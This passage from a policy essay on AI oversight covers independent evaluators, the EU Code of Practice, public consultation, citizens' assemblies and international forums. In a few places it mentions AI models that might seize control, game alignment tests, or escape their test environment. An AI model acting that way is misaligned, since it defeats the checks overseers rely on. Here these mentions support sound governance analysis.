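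The end of the veto answers part of this criticism, but the social ties and the lack of authority remain. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weak here, because a bank can't remove supervisors whose findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. But Gyges goes too far in saying the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because a company that only wanted a friendly evaluator could have found an easier one than METR. In May, METR (2026) had already agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report while finding the evidence for it inadequate.

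### Expertise, capture and delay

Critics of independent oversight often say that outsiders lack the expertise to judge frontier models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who studies AI risk, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make safety claims in a form that anyone could verify.

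She is probably right, but the companies judge their own models with the same immature science, so this is no reason to leave the judgement to them. Because the methods are immature, evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that other researchers can improve them. In the meantime, evaluators can also check plainer facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether managers passed on a report of an incident.

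Independent bodies can also fall under the industry's influence, as the stockbrokers' association did, and the revolving door is as much a risk for evaluators as for agencies. As a modest precaution, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether licensed evaluators were still independent of the AI industry and whether there were enough of them. Splitting up the work would help more. If one body collected the money, another assigned the evaluators and a third imposed penalties, a company would have to influence all three to control the result. But each body could blame the others when something went wrong.

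Despite the objection about delay, assessments under the FRONTIER Act would not normally hold up a model's release, because the developer would not need its evaluator's permission. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Audits would certainly take up engineers' time, and each outsider with access to a company's systems is another person who might leak its secrets.

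Emergency orders are the exception. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, or about four and a half months, before Commerce had to make a fresh finding. By one estimate, the best closed models are about four months ahead of open ones, so a mistaken order could erase a developer's entire lead over them. The quick hearing, in which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, is therefore one of the bill's more important protections.

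## Multi-stakeholder, public and international arrangements

Outside evaluators can check a developer's work, but they do not represent the public. Governments and companies have tried several ways of bringing more people into decisions about AI. In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, governments, civil society and experts make or draft rules together. In a citizens' assembly, residents picked by lot study a question and recommend an answer. UN bodies include countries that have no frontier developer. Under nearly all these arrangements, someone other than the participants makes the final decision.

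| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who picks them | What they may decide | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 companies, campaign groups, academics and others | They answered an open call; the EU AI Office chose the chairs | Participants comment, and the chairs write the text | The Commission approved it; most large developers signed, but Meta refused |
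| US public comments | Anyone | Nobody | Nothing | Agencies read the comments but often change nothing |
| Snohomish County assembly | 29 residents | A lottery, balanced to match the population | Recommendations | The county council recognised the work |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and a partner | Principles for a test model | Anthropic later adopted one principle |
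| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The content of scientific reports | Governments can discuss the reports but need not act |
| Altman's proposed forum | Countries and companies | Not settled, but the US would lead | Safety standards and certificates | It is only a proposal |

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

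The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in detail how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) says that a developer that follows it gets a "presumption of compliance" with the parts of the Act the Code covers.

The AI Office first planned to draft the Code behind closed doors, but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office invited participants in July 2024, divided them into four working groups and appointed independent experts to chair them. The chairs wrote a draft, participants commented in online meetings or in writing within two weeks,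 and the chairs revised it. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025, two months late and without anyone voting on the text.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the fourth in March 2025. Critics disagree about whether this was too much access or too little. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that developers deserved a larger role, because the Act invites them to take part in drafting while others may only support the drafting, yet developers made up only about 4 percent of participants. EPD, a network that promotes democracy, complains that nearly half the participants came from industry and only 11 percent from civil society. Both figures for industry participation can be right, since "industry" includes trade associations and the many businesses that build products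 on other companies' models.

In a group of 1,000, those shares would be about 40 participants from model developers and 110 from civil society. But the chairs did not decide by the number of participants on each side, so access and staff probably mattered more. A large developer can send lawyers and engineers to a private workshop to explain why a clause won't work, while a charity with one policy officer has two weeks to read a long draft and respond alongside hundreds of others.

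### Whether the drafters diluted it

The main complaint about dilution concerned fundamental rights. Early drafts listed violations of these rights among the systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that signatories must assess. The third draft moved them to a secondary category, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *EU's general purpose AI code*. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups, objected that this made assessing risks to rights voluntary. The change also covered child sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent.

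The drafters replied that the businesses that build applications should be responsible for violations, because a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot foresee. This is reasonable for a recruitment tool, whose maker knows how employers will use it. The argument is weaker if the underlying model already rates women's applications lower, because every recruitment tool built on it may have the same fault. It is weaker still for abuse images, because a developer can remove them from the model's training data and test whether the model will produce more.

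CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds the legal objection that the code's drafters read the AI Act as covering only dangers from the most advanced capabilities, even though the Act itself gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of risk.

The final Code is a compromise. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to rights, so Birhane and colleagues' complaint that human rights protections became optional fits the third draft better than the final Code. The leading developers were already testing for most of the four dangers, so the requirement to assess them added relatively little to their work.

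Defenders of the concessions can argue that a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, came close to this argument. He said that developers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code. He also said that members of the Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

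Suppose there are ten equally risky developers. A strict code that cuts each signatory's risk by 40 percent but attracts only three developers would reduce total risk by 12 percent. A milder code that cuts each signatory's risk by 20 percent but attracts nine would reduce the total by 18 percent. On these invented figures, the concessions needed to attract more signatories are worth making.

But the calculation assumes that developers who refuse to sign do nothing, and the AI Act binds them anyway. If the Act alone made each refuser cut its risk by 15 percent, the strict code would reduce the total by 22.5 percent and the milder one by 19.5 percent. The drafters therefore had more bargaining power than the word "voluntary" suggests. By opting out, Meta lost the easier way of showing compliance, and the Commission can still fine it for breaking the Act. EPD overlooks this when it says Meta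 could opt out without consequence. How much bargaining power the Act gave the drafters depended on whether developers expected the Commission to enforce it.

Policy on rights moved in a direction that suited developers, but the drafters had their own reason for the change, and it is hard to tell whether that reason or the developers' wishes mattered more. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, criticises the "closed-doors process" with industry, while the Commission says the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the workshops. Outsiders could check the developers' influence if they had a record of what each developer asked for to compare with the changes in the next draft. Industry groups called the final Code too restrictive and civil society called it too deferential, but complaints from both sides don't show that the drafters found the right balance.

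### Who brings evidence to American regulators

US agencies usually consult by publishing a proposal or a list of questions and inviting written comments from anyone. Large companies could use this to flood an agency with technical material, a form of information capture that Wei and colleagues describe. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) tested whether companies do this. They collected comments on 40 federal AI consultations, removed the short and duplicate ones, and counted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

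Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities cited nearly ten. Civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as much as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as much. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses.

About half the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. 38 of them, or 5 percent, accounted for 55 percent of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations that keep introducing their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

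This is useful evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research in public comments, but it cannot show what companies omit. Businesses may also leave citing sources to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues go beyond their data when they call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen a policymaker's options. They did not record which policies the comments supported, and a group can cite many kinds of source to support a single demand.

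The study could not measure whether the citations influenced anyone, because many of the consultations never led to a rule. Earlier research it reviews suggests that evidence and influence are only loosely related. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, of 854 federal rules, found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where they cited a public comment.

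The analysis leaves out most members of the public because the researchers excluded comments under two pages long. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of those 10,452 comments. The exclusion makes sense in a study of citations, but an agency that looked only for citations would miss a nurse's account of what an AI tool did to one patient.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined who answers such invitations in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on open-weight models (about one per million people), and Colombia 73 on its plan for adopting AI. In Colombia, academics supplied more than half of the comments, and only one came from someone classed simply as an individual. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments advertised its consultation widely and that officials did not appear responsive to the comments.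 The low response rate matters more because open invitations mostly reach people who already follow policy, who are not typical of the public.

### A citizens' assembly in Washington State

Selection by lot is meant to correct this. The most fully reported recent example was in spring 2026 in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, where residents considered how the county government should use AI. Journalists had revealed that local officials were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy, and two county councillors then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. Five foundations paid for the assembly, according to Barrett and Greene, and a non-profit called Civic Genius ran it.

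Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It chose 40 of those who replied so that the group would resemble the county's population. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 took part, including a social worker, a retired engineer and a software engineer who used AI every day. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare.

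Over three weekends the members questioned professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, such as a heart attack patient's call to an unhelpful AI operator. Some were annoyed to learn that the county already used a range of AI tools, including one that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. They disagreed about details. One group wanted the county to drop any system with an error rate above 15 percent, while others wanted a limit of 5 percent.

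On the last day the members voted anonymously by phone, and 35 proposals got the 80 percent support needed to pass. The members wanted humans to make final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk and plan audits. A proposal that AI should help employees rather than replace whole departments got 79 percent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

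The process had some weaknesses. Facilitators kept steering discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres, because the county had asked about its own use of AI. Several members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to put them in an appendix. The county executive also kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people whose work they were trying to regulate.

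A group of 29 is also small. If organisers drew it at random, a community that makes up 2 percent of the county would have about a 56 percent chance of having no member in it (0.98^29). Balancing the group by age, sex and race helps, but it cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI or politics among people who answer such a letter.

The assembly's members presented their report to the council on 8 July. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised their work. This recognition did not commit the council to adopting any of the proposals, though councillors have said they will consider turning some into law. An earlier HeraldNet editorial, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, said the council was expected to hold public hearings and explain why it would or would not adopt each proposal. New America's *Assembling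 in the Age of AI*, which announces a November event about the assembly, mentions the recommendations but no law based on them.

### Could an assembly decide about frontier AI?

The Snohomish members showed that people who strongly disagree at first can agree on specific rules, but those rules were for county offices. Other assemblies have considered AI more broadly. In November 2025, two universities assembled 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI in June 2026. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, a report calls for a permanent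 one in Britain.

Ireland is a promising place to try it, because a parliamentary committee there formally reviews an assembly's recommendations before the government responds. An Irish assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, and voters ended it in a referendum the next year. In France, by contrast, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter" and then dropped or weakened many of them. These outcomes probably depended less on the quality of the discussion than on what politicians had committed to do afterwards.

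The most ambitious proposal is a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, that would help set the pace of AI development. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, propose it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the AI race resembles a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate but gives up if they expect the others to desert. It is not, in their view, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

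The difference depends on how much a lead is worth. In the earlier example of two developers, each got 8 if both slowed down and 5 if both raced, while a developer that raced alone got 10 and left its rival with 2. Suppose racing alone yields only 6, because the leader's own model could ruin it. A developer then does better to slow down if its rival does (8 rather than 6), but still does better to race if its rival races (5 rather than 2). If *p* is the chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down yields 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and racing yields 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better once *p* is above 0.6, so a developer that is reasonably confident in its rival has reason to slow down without a world government forcing it.

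Landemore and Tang think that confidence requires both verification and a witness every side believes. They doubt that evaluators brought in by the companies to judge models against the companies' own thresholds could reassure a rival government. An assembly drawn from many countries might be more credible on how much risk is acceptable. But it would still need technical experts to check whether a laboratory had kept its promise, and they could not enter an American or Chinese laboratory without permission. If executives or governments value a lone lead at 10 rather than 6, reassurance will not make them slow down.

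### Experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small model on each list and found that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

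The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on public input without making it less useful. In 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, for its Claude 3 models. The company kept control over Claude's principles, and its staff led the writing of the much longer constitution it published in 2026.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design "democratic inputs to AI", such as online deliberation tools, and then set up a small team to build on their work. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave, and changed some of its published guidelines where respondents' views differed from them. Participants in both companies' projects influenced how a chatbot answers questions, but had no say over whether the company trained a more powerful one. The companies also chose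 what to ask and what to do with the answers.

### The United Nations and Altman's forum

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members do not represent their governments. They summarise research without telling governments what to do. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It is open to every member state and to companies and civil society, but it cannot make binding rules.

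The panel may be most useful to countries that have no AI safety institute and would otherwise rely on what developers tell them. But it has no power to inspect models, so it too depends on what developers disclose. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants the dialogue to include the conclusions of citizens' assemblies around the world, which would give more people a voice, although the dialogue has no power to make decisions.

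Altman's proposal would have more leverage. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summarises it as a US-led international forum that would certify companies, countries and safety standards. Countries that complied would get access to frontier models and markets, and could lose it if they stopped complying.

He models the forum on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The agency has a broad membership and a board of 35 countries oversees it, but the treaty behind most of its inspections treats five nuclear powers differently from everyone else. A forum led by the United States would be less equal from the start, because the country that wrote the rules would also be home to most of the companies selling certified models. It could refuse to certify a foreign rival for commercial reasons while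 claiming to act on safety grounds, which would be capture by entry barrier on an international scale.

AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can measure uranium, because a developer can copy a model's weights in hours. They could count large clusters of AI chips instead, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. Threatening to withhold models also has limited effect while open-weight models are nearly as capable.

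### Countries without a frontier developer

James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, objects that the countries of the Global South are left watching while American companies and officials settle who will have authority over AI. In September 2026 the companies were asking for rules at the UN Security Council while privately designing their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Austin points out that the body copies FINRA, but no federal agency would oversee it.

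The objection is strong because these countries already bear some of the risk. Even Australia, a rich American ally, did not learn of the break-in at its health portal until months later. A poorer country may be less likely to notice such an attack and have less influence over the company responsible. The all-affected principle gives its people a claim to be heard.

Countries that haven't been invited into decisions about AI can still gain influence by adopting the same rules. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year in profit in one country, and meeting that country's testing rule would cost $20 million a year. The developer would probably leave. If six such countries adopted the same rule and accepted the same test, the developer would still spend $20 million a year, but it would be doing so to keep $30 million in profit, which would give it a reason to stay. The EU already has this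 kind of influence because its market is large. Smaller countries would have to agree on a rule first, and a developer could try to break up the group by offering one of them a data centre.

### Giving participants some power

Well-funded participants have an advantage wherever taking part requires time and staff. Paying people helps, but the 29 members of the Snohomish assembly received only $500 each for three weekends. New America says they worked more than 1,000 hours in total, which makes their pay at most about $14.50 an hour, below Washington's minimum wage. In a process like the EU's, public money could pay campaign groups and small developers to read drafts and hire technical advisers.

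Selecting members by lot stops a company from filling an assembly with its own people, but the organisers can still choose the question, the speakers and the reading material. An assembly can therefore suffer information capture too. A right to call their own witnesses and add a subject to the agenda could protect members from this.

Consensus tends to favour weak rules because every group that must agree can demand a concession. Suppose a rule needs the support of four groups, each of which independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting a strict version and a 95 percent chance of accepting a mild one. The strict rule has about a 24 percent chance of passing and the mild one about 81 percent. The 80 percent threshold in Snohomish had a similar effect, since six members could block any proposal. The organisers softened it by also reporting the proposals that won more than half the votes,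 so the council could see which ideas were popular but divisive.

Consultation can also make a decision look legitimate when the people consulted had no influence on it. A common remedy is to make officials publish their reasons for rejecting advice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on assemblies and data, says that some governments have to do this, and that organisers often pass on only recommendations with more than 75 percent support. Published reasons make it harder to ignore people quietly, but officials can learn to write reasons that would survive a lawsuit without reconsidering anything. The study of 854 federal rules described by Tran and colleagues gives this explanation for why agencies cite so many comments they don't follow.

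A binding trigger goes further by requiring officials to act when a specified event occurs. A county could require its council to vote within 90 days on every proposal that 80 percent of an assembly supports. The council could still reject a proposal, but each councillor would have to vote on the record. Letting the council refuse is appropriate when 29 unelected people are advising a county of more than 800,000.

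Triggers are also the best answer to the complaint that deliberation is slow, because they let people deliberate before an emergency begins. The EU's Code took about a year to write, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. Citizens and legislators could agree in advance that if evaluators find a model can escape its test environment, the developer must stop using it until a named official has reviewed the evidence. Somebody would have to revisit the trigger regularly, because a developer could learn to pass the test it relies on.
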